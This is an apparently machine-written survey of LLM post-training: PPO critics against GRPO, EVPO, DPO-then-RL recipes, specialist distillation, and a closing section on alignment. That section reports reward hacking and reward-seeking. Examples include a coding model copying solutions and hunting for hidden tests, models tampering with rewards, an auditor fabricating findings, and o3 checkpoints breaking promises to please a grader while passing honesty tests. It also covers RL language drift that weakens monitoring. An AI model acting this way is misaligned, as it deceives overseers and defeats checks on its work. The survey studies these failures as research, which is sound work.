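Bootstrapping contributed little to PPO's results at the light end. On a scale from 0 to 1, PPO without bootstrapping (λ = 1) scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size. So the critic helped there mainly by providing a baseline that could change from one action to the next.

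These results help reconcile two earlier studies of control tasks. De Oliveira and colleagues found that PPO clearly beat critic-free methods on most tasks, but they collected experience from only eight parallel environments. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Group Policy Gradient*, reported that a critic-free method matched or beat PPO on standard benchmarks and made better use of parallel simulations.

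### Mathematics and terminal agents

For mathematics, Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 10,000 problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. They ran each setting three times. These are average scores on five benchmarks, where the untrained model scored 20.0:

| Rollouts per batch | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
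| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

The best version of PPO led GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16. At batch sizes of 1,024 and above, GRPO beat heavily bootstrapped PPO and tied with the other two versions of PPO. A developer who bootstraps lightly therefore gains no accuracy from keeping the critic at large batch sizes, and loses little.

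The agent experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which ran shell commands for up to 64 turns and up to 65,536 tokens. Hidden tests then checked the result. Averaged over two benchmarks of terminal tasks, the initial model scored 18.0 and the trained ones scored:

| Rollouts per batch | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
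| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO led by up to 5.9 points at a batch size of 512, but its lead had disappeared by 2,048. In mathematics, GRPO had caught up with the same two versions of PPO by 256 or 1,024, so the critic's advantage again lasted to larger batch sizes on the longer task. But the two settings also differ in their models, data and training systems, so task length may not fully explain the difference.

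The researchers did only one training run for each agent setting. They repeated the evaluation eight times, which shows how much a score varies between tests of the same model but not between training runs. PPO was ahead in all four comparisons at the smaller batches, so luck is less likely to explain the general pattern than the size of any one gap. The researchers tested the formula only on the control tasks, so they can't confirm that alignment and noise produced the language-model results. Both models are small, and it is unknown whether the crossover would be in a similar place for a model a hundred times as large.

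PPO's critic also received information that many developers can't provide. This included reference solutions in mathematics, and the hidden tests and target state in terminal tasks. The extra information made little difference in mathematics, where using an ordinary critic changed validation accuracy by at most 0.9 points at every batch size the researchers tried. They didn't repeat the check for agents, where knowing the tests might help more.

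### What the critic saves and what it costs

At small compute budgets, the critic saved more compute than it used. On terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and 128 rollouts per batch used an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed batches of 512 and 342 GPU-hours to reach a similar score. The estimate leaves out about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which several runs can share. Adding all of it to one run would raise PPO's total to 141, still less than half of GRPO's. The estimate also omits the processors that run the agent's commands, and including them would favor the smaller batch.

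At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18% to 29% less compute. PPO's critic was then an expense without a benefit.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, timed the parts of a PPO update for a 4-billion-parameter model doing mathematics on eight GPUs:

| Part of the update | Median time |
|---|---|
| Generating responses | 181 seconds |
| Training the policy | 160 seconds |
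| Training the critic | 151 seconds |
| Computing the critic's predictions | 38 seconds |
| Whole update, including smaller parts | 582 seconds |

The critic took 189 seconds, about a third of the total. Removing it would leave time for almost 50% more updates. In the invented example, GRPO needed 2.8 times as many rollouts at small batches, so a critic that took this share of the time would still save time overall. GRPO's disadvantage shrinks as batches grow, and eventually the critic takes more time than it saves.

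The choice depends partly on how much compute rollouts take. In Wei and colleagues' agent experiments, generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time, so getting more out of each rollout mattered more than saving compute on training. PPO has the same bottleneck. Offline DPO avoids it, and Besta and colleagues compare its computing profile to that of supervised fine-tuning. A smaller critic, like those Liu and colleagues tested, could also favor PPO, but Wei and colleagues didn't vary the critic's size.

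### Did every batch size get a fair test?

Wei and colleagues gave every agent run 200 updates regardless of batch size, so GRPO trained on 25,600 rollouts at a batch size of 128 and 102,400 at 512. With four times as many updates, the smaller batch might have reached a similar score in less than 342 GPU-hours. Comparing the two methods at equal batch sizes avoids this problem because both used the same number of rollouts.

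They also kept the policy's learning rate the same at every batch size. Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent (2026) found in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* that this can waste a lot of data. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems until it reached a target score. Doubling the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 responses at the same learning rate required 67% more responses in total. When they also multiplied the learning rate by √2, the increase disappeared.

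With this square-root rule, the model learned at a similar rate per response for batches of 512 to 8,192 responses. At 16,384, it needed 60% more responses than at 1,024. Up to 8,192, larger batches saved time because the hardware generates text more efficiently when it works on many responses at once. The same 122,880 responses took 11.9 hours in batches of 1,024 and 8.4 hours in batches of 8,192. Critic-free training with large batches may therefore take less time than the number of rollouts suggests.

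By the same rule, a batch of 4 would need a learning rate 32 times lower than a batch of 4,096. If Wei and colleagues' learning rate was too high for their smallest batches, it probably hurt GRPO more than PPO, because GRPO's gradients are noisier. That could explain some of PPO's lead at those sizes. Better learning rates at the large batches could also have shown differences between methods that appeared to tie.

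### Explained variance and EVPO

The right choice can change during a run too, because a critic usually starts out poor and improves. A cheap way to monitor this is explained variance, which compares the critic's errors with the spread of the actual rewards:

explained variance = 1 − variance of (reward − prediction) / variance of reward

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which have a variance of 0.25. If the critic predicts 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, its errors have a variance of 0.10, so its explained variance is 0.6. If it predicts 0.5 every time, its explained variance is 0. If it predicts 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, its explained variance is −0.6, and a developer would do better to ignore the critic and subtract the average reward.

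Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, use this measure to switch between the two baselines. Let S be the variance of the true values at different points, E the variance of the critic's errors in estimating those values, and R the remaining randomness in the outcome. If the critic's errors are independent of that randomness, then

explained variance = (S − E) / (S + R)

Explained variance is positive exactly when the critic's errors vary less than the values it has to predict. A low positive number doesn't necessarily mean the critic is bad. If S is 0.04 and R is 0.20, even a perfect critic has an explained variance of only 0.17.

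EVPO (April 2026) calculates explained variance from each group of rollouts. If the explained variance is positive, EVPO uses the critic's predictions as the baseline; otherwise, it uses the group's average reward. Both modes set λ to 1, so EVPO tests the critic only as a baseline.

Pan and colleagues tried it on Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), FrozenLake, WebShop and competition mathematics. They used a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics and a 3-billion-parameter one for the rest. These are the best validation success rates during training:

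| | PPO | GRPO | DAPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4% | 15.6% | 16.2% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake | 61.1% | 23.4% | 20.7% | 68.4% |
| WebShop | 25.2% | 14.3% | 12.7% | 30.3% |
| Mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 38.5% | 41.6% |

PPO beat the critic-free methods on the three multi-turn tasks and was slightly behind on mathematics, while EVPO did best on all four. Each score comes from only 32 test problems, with 16 attempts at each. EVPO's lead over DAPO on mathematics amounts to solving one more of the 32 problems on every attempt, so it is much less convincing than the result on Sokoban.

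The training curves suggest why switching helped. On Sokoban, PPO's explained variance stayed low and its gradients were unusually large for about 150 updates. Replacing the critic with the average reward for the first 50 updates made PPO learn faster, as did pretraining the critic. EVPO generally used the average reward often at first and less as the critic improved. On FrozenLake, it used the average more often again when progress stalled around update 80, which a single permanent switch like Li2SAO's would not allow.

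Pan and colleagues also tried switching points of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, but zero worked best. Their guarantee that EVPO chooses the less noisy baseline assumes that the true explained variance is known, and a small group of rollouts gives only a rough estimate. EVPO also has to train the critic even when it doesn't use the critic's estimates, so it saves no memory compared with PPO.

Higher explained variance can indicate that a critic is better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues compared nine versions of one critic from different stages of training. Given a correct and an incorrect response to the same problem, the earliest version scored the correct one higher about 77% of the time, and the last did so 84% of the time. This accuracy closely tracked explained variance as both rose.

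A critic that explains more of the variance in rewards doesn't always produce a better policy, though. At the last token of a response, Wei and colleagues' mathematics critic explained 97% of the variance when given the reference solution and 53% without it. The policies trained with the two critics scored within 0.3 points of each other on the five benchmarks.

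## Do developers choose between DPO and reinforcement learning, or use both?

Developers use both. Most of the experiments above compare two methods applied to the same starting model, but a developer building a finished model can run DPO first and reinforcement learning afterwards, or train several models separately and combine them.

The evidence about these choices in technical reports varies in strength. A few reports include an ablation, which compares the scores of models trained with and without a particular stage. More often, reports only explain why the developers chose a method. Many just list the stages, which shows that the recipe worked as a whole but not that every stage was necessary.

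### Llama 3 and Tülu 3

Meta chose DPO for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the team also tried on-policy algorithms such as PPO, but DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions in ways a program can check. Meta gave no scores for this comparison, so readers can't examine the evidence for it. PPO's results depend heavily on its settings, and better tuning might have changed the outcome.

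Llama 3's preference data were also more up to date than the data in ordinary offline DPO. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) outlines six rounds of training, and in each one Meta trained a reward model, sampled several responses to each prompt, fine-tuned on the best ones and then ran DPO. The best models from earlier rounds wrote the responses for new preference pairs, so the pairs stayed fairly close to what the current policy would write. Meta left formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response, out of the DPO loss because training on them could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly.

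Tülu 3, an open recipe from November 2024, used DPO for preference training and then PPO for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert, its first author, describes supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, then reinforcement learning on only about 10,000 prompts. DPO mostly improved conversational style, though it helped other skills too. PPO then improved mathematics and similar skills without lowering overall performance. OLMo 2 followed the same three stages, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports further gains from the reinforcement learning stage.

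### A measured test of DPO before reinforcement learning

The Allen Institute for AI kept this order for its next models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) includes the ablation missing from the earlier accounts. The team took a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model after supervised fine-tuning and added DPO, reinforcement learning or both. For reinforcement learning, they used a form of GRPO with several changes taken from DAPO and Dr. GRPO.

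| | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Running DPO first raised the final average by 2.2 points. Testing noise is unlikely to explain the gap, since the team's own measurements of benchmark noise imply an error of roughly 0.2 points in such an average. But the scores come from one run of each recipe, and variation between training runs could be larger than the testing noise.

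In these averages, reinforcement learning added 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 points directly after supervised fine-tuning. That doesn't support the statement in *Olmo 3* that reinforcement learning brings greater improvements after DPO. DPO seems to have raised the model's score before reinforcement learning began, and most of that gain lasted, but it doesn't seem to have made reinforcement learning more effective.

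Each reinforcement learning run in this test lasted 1,000 steps, so more steps might have closed some of the gap. When the team extended the run for its 32-billion-parameter model from 750 steps to 2,300, the score on AIME 2025 rose from 72.5 to 78.1 and performance had not leveled off. The team did not do a matching run without DPO.

The preferred responses in the preference pairs came from Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones came from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. The idea, which the team calls delta learning, is that a model can learn from a clear difference in quality even when the better response is no longer worth imitating. A development version of the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3. Further supervised training on the preferred responses lowered that average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

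That is good evidence that the contrast helps, since the preferred responses were the same in both runs. The DPO stage also benefited from another developer's models, help that the reinforcement learning stage did not get in the same form. A team without a suitable pair of models to sample from might gain less.

### Which stage improves what?

The usual description is that DPO handles style and reinforcement learning handles mathematics and code. The scores of Olmo's two 32-billion-parameter models after each stage fit this only partly. The Think model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct model answers directly. The reinforcement learning scores are for the 3.1 versions:

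| | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

DPO greatly improved chat performance, but reinforcement learning then reversed some or all of that improvement. Reinforcement learning contributed most of the gain in mathematics, while DPO contributed more than reinforcement learning in programming for both models. DPO lowered the Think model's score on following precise instructions. Reinforcement learning on prompts with constraints that a program could check then nearly doubled that score.

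The stages ran in a fixed order, so these results don't isolate the effect of each method. Reinforcement learning might have improved programming more if DPO had not already improved it.

A DPO checkpoint with lower benchmark scores can be the better starting point for reinforcement learning. For the Instruct models, the team filtered the chat pairs so that the two responses differed by at most 100 tokens. This made the model more concise and lowered its mathematics scores, but the more concise model ended up better after reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the team conjectures that a concise model makes better use of the limit of about 8,000 tokens per response.

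Tool use came mainly from supervised examples. On a benchmark of function calls, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 57.0 after supervised fine-tuning and 58.8 at the end of training. More recent models learn agent tasks directly through reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report from NVIDIA, describes one reinforcement learning stage that covers terminal use, software engineering and web search, along with mathematics, chat, safety and instruction following. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on text and images together.

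Reinforcement learning has also taken over tasks that no program can check. DeepSeek no longer trains a conventional reward model for these tasks. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy grades responses against a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its responses. DeepSeek explains that a model that can reason about a response needs only a small amount of varied human annotation to judge it well.

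Lambert and Timbers' outlines of six models from 2026 don't include DPO, although a developer could still use it while training a specialist. DPO's absence is evidence only about adoption, and adding a DPO stage might still have helped any of the six.

The same caution applies to the growth in spending on reinforcement learning. Lambert calculates that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 5% as many GPU-hours as its pre-training. For Beam, which Reflection released in October 2026, the figure was over 170%.

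### Distillation from specialist models

Many developers in 2026 used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models, then combined them into one. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, established this approach. Xiaomi fine-tuned a general model, then trained a specialist for each domain, mostly with reinforcement learning. Finally, it used the specialists to teach a single student model, a step called multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

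The student writes a response to, say, a mathematics problem. The mathematics specialist then reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. In the simplest version, the training signal for a token is

advantage = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

Suppose the student is equally likely to write tokens A and B, while the teacher gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. If the student writes A, the advantage is log(0.9 / 0.5), about +0.59. If it writes B, the advantage is about −1.61. The average advantage over the student's samples is minus the student's KL divergence from the teacher, so training brings the student's distribution closer to the teacher's.

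Every token gets its own signal without a critic, but the signal measures agreement with the teacher, not whether the token led to a correct answer. Someone therefore has to train a good teacher first, and DeepSeek still used GRPO for that.

Clipping can still be useful without a value head. NVIDIA applies PPO's clipping to these advantages and adds IcePop's mask, because its student samples and trains asynchronously. DeepSeek found the single-token signal noisy and often unstable, so it compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary instead. In the example, this gives the average of −0.51 every time instead of randomly giving either +0.59 or −1.61. Comparing the whole vocabulary takes more engineering, since it has over 100,000 tokens and the teachers can be very large.

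The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) describe similar recipes, as do third-party research notes on *Kimi K3*. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 combined its specialists in an older way:

| Model | Specialists | How the developer combined them |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Number not reported | Distillation, by default alongside other rewards |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | Distillation over the whole vocabulary |
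| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than ten | Two rounds of distillation, after mixed reinforcement learning |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve | Distillation over the whole vocabulary, with no other objective |
| Motif 3 | Seven | Distillation on sampled tokens, with no rewards from checks |
| Kimi K3 | Nine | Distillation |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Three | Supervised training on specialists' responses, then more reinforcement learning |

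DeepSeek is the clearest example of a company replacing a reinforcement learning stage with distillation. For V3.2, in December 2025, it trained six specialist models, fine-tuned one model on their responses, and then trained that model with GRPO on a mixture of tasks. In V4, distillation replaced that final GRPO stage. NVIDIA kept a mixed-task stage and followed it with distillation.

### Is it better than one mixed run?

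The developers' reasons are plausible. NVIDIA explains that each new environment leaves fewer samples per domain in a batch, which weakens the signal for each domain and makes the domains hard to balance. DeepSeek says distillation avoids the performance loss that often follows mixed reinforcement learning or merging the specialists' weights. Lambert and Timbers add that separate teams can train specialists at the same time.

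Measurements are scarcer. Xiaomi reports that its student matched or beat the strongest specialist in most domains. This shows that combining the specialists lost little performance, but not that one long mixed run would have done worse.

*Olmo 3* reports evidence in favor of mixing domains. Training on one domain at a time produced higher training rewards than training on the mixture, but no better test results. Training only on precise instructions also hurt chat, while the mixture improved instruction following and kept chat scores high. These runs used a 7-billion-parameter model and four broad domains. NVIDIA's mixture was much wider, so mixing could help at Olmo's scale but cause problems at NVIDIA's.

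The distillation run may be unnecessary in some cases. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines specialists that share a base model by solving a least-squares problem for each layer, which finds the weights whose outputs come closest to each specialist's on text that the specialist wrote. This takes only a few hundred answers from each specialist. The combined model was more accurate on average than any of the specialists, after the researchers removed a few answers that had fallen into loops. Developers still need training when the teachers and the student differ in size or architecture.

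### What closed laboratories have not disclosed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published full post-training recipes for their leading models, so outsiders don't know whether those models go through a DPO stage, whether their reinforcement learning uses a critic or PPO's clipping, or how much of their ability comes from specialists. OpenAI used PPO for InstructGPT in 2022 but may have changed its methods since.

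## Does stronger optimization give better-aligned models?

Post-training can raise a model's training score, make the model behave more as people want, or both. A good critic and well-chosen clipping limits directly help only with the score, because they make the policy better at earning whatever reward the developer has defined. How much people benefit depends on how closely that reward matches what they want.

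The problem is older than PPO. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent playing a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

### Reward over-optimization in PPO

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimized too strongly against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used most of them to train other reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a policy on one of these models' scores, and treated the original model's scores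 as the policy's true quality.

The training score kept rising, but true quality rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, this formula fit the results:

true quality = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the setup. If a is 1 and b is 0.4 (invented numbers), the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence from the starting model | True quality |
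|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.8 |
| 148 | 0 |

At a divergence of 148, the model is no better than it was before training, even though its training score is far higher.

Better reward models delay the decline. Gao and colleagues could fit every size of reward model with the same a, changing only b. In the example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to 106 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

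In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty had only about the same effect on true quality as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each update, and this seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty did, for reasons they couldn't explain. This is a hint that clipping may affect a model's behavior as well as the stability of its training.

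They also advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different algorithms have optimized. Choosing the best of 1,000 sampled responses produces a divergence of only about 5.9, while PPO needs a much larger divergence for a similar effect. A PPO model and a DPO model with the same divergence may therefore be at different points on their curves.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

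DPO can be overoptimized even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that stops training on a pair once the gap between its responses is wide enough. They ran each method at seven penalty strengths, and GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

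With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Runs with weak penalties did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula fit these win rates well too. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest held up better and showed little or no decline with IPO. This supports the IPO developers' argument for giving the gap a fixed target.

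Overoptimization probably has a different cause in offline DPO than in PPO. A PPO policy finds responses that its reward model overrates, while offline DPO can shift probability toward bad responses outside its dataset without ever sampling them. Rafailov and colleagues also attribute the problem to an under-constrained objective.

DPO's usual training statistics don't reveal the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate. The probability of preferred responses was also ambiguous, because as it fell, win rates first improved and then got worse. A developer therefore has to sample from the model at several points during training and have a person or another model judge the results.

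Length was one feature that DPO exploited. The length of a model's own responses predicted their implicit reward best in the smallest model. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

These experiments and those of Gao and colleagues show that both PPO and DPO can overshoot. They don't show which does so sooner, because they used different models, data and judges.

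### Loopholes in coding rewards

A program that checks answers doesn't have a reward model's errors, but it can have loopholes. When Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on coding tasks, the model downloaded solutions from GitHub and searched the file system for hidden tests, according to the news site The Decoder. With a pass-or-fail reward, a copied solution that passes earns the same reward as one the model worked out itself.

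Z.ai responded with a rule-based filter that flags suspicious actions and a language model that judges whether each flagged action is a shortcut. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the system returned dummy data for blocked actions so that training could continue.

GLM-5.2 tried such shortcuts more often than GLM-5.1. Z.ai had just switched from GRPO to PPO, but GLM-5.2 was also more capable and trained on longer tasks, which gave it more opportunities to cheat. Nobody has published a comparison that separates the effects of these changes for GLM-5.2.

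A better critic wouldn't solve the problem, because it is trained to predict the reward the program actually gives. If finding the hidden tests makes a pass more likely, an accurate critic will give that step a high advantage, just as it would for finding a bug. Good credit assignment could even make the shortcut easier to learn.

Other experiments have produced similar behavior on purpose. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in flaws, such as a chance for the model to tamper with its own reward. Models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that current AI systems routinely behave this way, for example by writing code that handles only the test cases or playing down problems in their work.

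Reward design can matter a lot even when the training method is always reinforcement learning. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. When they scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same model were more robust. To keep false alarms low, the researchers also had to include models with no hidden bad behavior.

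### Does reinforcement learning teach models to please the grader?

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking. Reward-hacking is exploiting a loophole, as the boat did, and doesn't require any idea of what a reward is. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will score well and acts on it. A model that considers faking its test results, and decides against it only because a grader might notice, is reward-seeking even though it behaves as the developer wanted.

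Good behavior can therefore hide reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to expose it by fine-tuning two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; the other set reversed these preferences. A model that follows its grader should behave differently from one that follows its developers. They used documents because a capable model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt or recognize them as a test.

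The models came from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and had no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it broke the promise:

| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
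| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model also sided more with the grader on style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the results changed much less over training, which makes it less likely that the later models were simply more responsive to any document.

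Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Changing the documents' description of the grader shifted the model's behavior by 33 percentage points on average. In a version that had already learned to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points.

These results are worrying partly because a reward-seeking model can do well on safety tests. The late o3 model kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader valued honesty, so it would have looked trustworthy on a test that visibly rewarded honesty.

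The effect may not appear in every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and did not find it. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it is weak evidence about o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

The variety of the training tasks could be one reason for the difference. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and collaborators, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favors strategies that work in many environments. If a developer divides training equally among 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in 1% of the training,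 while working out what the grader rewards can earn it in all of them.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start of training, enough variety in the tasks can make it dominant by the end. If that is right, the broad task mixtures that many developers now use can encourage reward-seeking that benchmark scores don't show.

None of this work on reward-seeking compares PPO with DPO. It concerns reinforcement learning in general, so it gives no reason to think that removing the critic or switching from PPO to GRPO would reduce reward-seeking.

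### Safety and variety

Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO directly in their SafeRLHF experiments. PPO lost its lead when its reward model was trained only on safety, because the policy often refused to answer. This is a simple form of over-optimization, in which PPO improved the one quality its reward measured at the expense of another that people wanted.

DPO can also make models much safer. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, first taught Llama-2-7B to reason about why a request might be harmful. They then used DPO on pairs of the model's own responses, which another model had scored for harm. These are the shares of harmful requests that still got a harmful response:

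| | Plain requests | Requests in altered writing styles | Requests using persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 69.8% | 61.0% | 13.5% |
| Supervised safety training with reasoning | 14.1% | 11.3% | 7.6% |
| DPO | 6.6% | 5.8% | 1.5% |

Most of the improvement on plain requests came from the supervised safety examples, but DPO then cut the remaining failures by about half. These rows compare DPO with supervised training, so they can't show how PPO or GRPO would have done with the same data.

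Stronger optimization can also make a model's responses less varied, which matters to anyone who wants several ideas or a range of viewpoints. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that such entropy collapse can make further reinforcement learning ineffective or even harmful. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) examines the same problem at the level of whole strategies. Its derivation gives the change in a response's probability after one update as

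change in π(response) = learning rate · π(response) · f + noise

Here f is the sum of the advantages of the policy's responses, each weighted by its probability and by how much training on it affects the response in question. A rare strategy can therefore disappear even if it works as well as a common one, because it gains from fewer similar successes.

### Is offline training easier to control?

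A developer who uses offline DPO can read every training example before the model sees it. The model also cannot discover a loophole during training and earn reward for using it. If something goes wrong, the developer may be able to find the source. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reported in September 2026 that the company Goodfire had traced unwanted behavior in its models to individual examples used in preference training. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains in capability.

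Reinforcement learning can also make a model harder to monitor. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studied reasoning models whose written reasoning drifts into strange or seemingly meaningless language. He proved that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards puts no limit on this drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does. He also proved that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. In his experiments, the drift arose on new kinds of reasoning tasks, where the base model couldn't already produce the target behavior.

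That is a strong argument for supervised fine-tuning when people need to read a model's reasoning, but a weaker one for DPO, which can move probability away from both responses in a pair to text that nobody has checked.

The main objection to offline training is that carefully chosen data doesn't guarantee the intended behavior. Razin and colleagues' model became much less likely to refuse unsafe requests after DPO on data meant to teach refusal, and the DPO models that summarized Reddit posts often got worse within one pass through a fixed dataset. In both cases, training didn't include evaluating the model's new outputs, so it couldn't correct them.

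Reinforcement learning can correct such mistakes if the reward penalizes them, and developers can also use it to reward good behavior directly. OpenAI reported broad improvements from rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) replicated the main results on GPT-OSS-20B with only 100 steps of GRPO. The model improved on subjects outside its training and on separate alignment benchmarks, and it better resisted prompts to adopt a harmful persona. The gains were much smaller on other models, perhaps because the training data weren't good enough for them or because newer models had less room to improve.

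A developer can get some of the advantages of both approaches by sampling pairs of responses from the current model and then training on them with DPO. People can still inspect the data before each round, and the pairs reflect the model's latest mistakes. But someone has to judge the pairs, and a judge that overlooks a shortcut will teach the model to use it, whichever loss the developer chooses.
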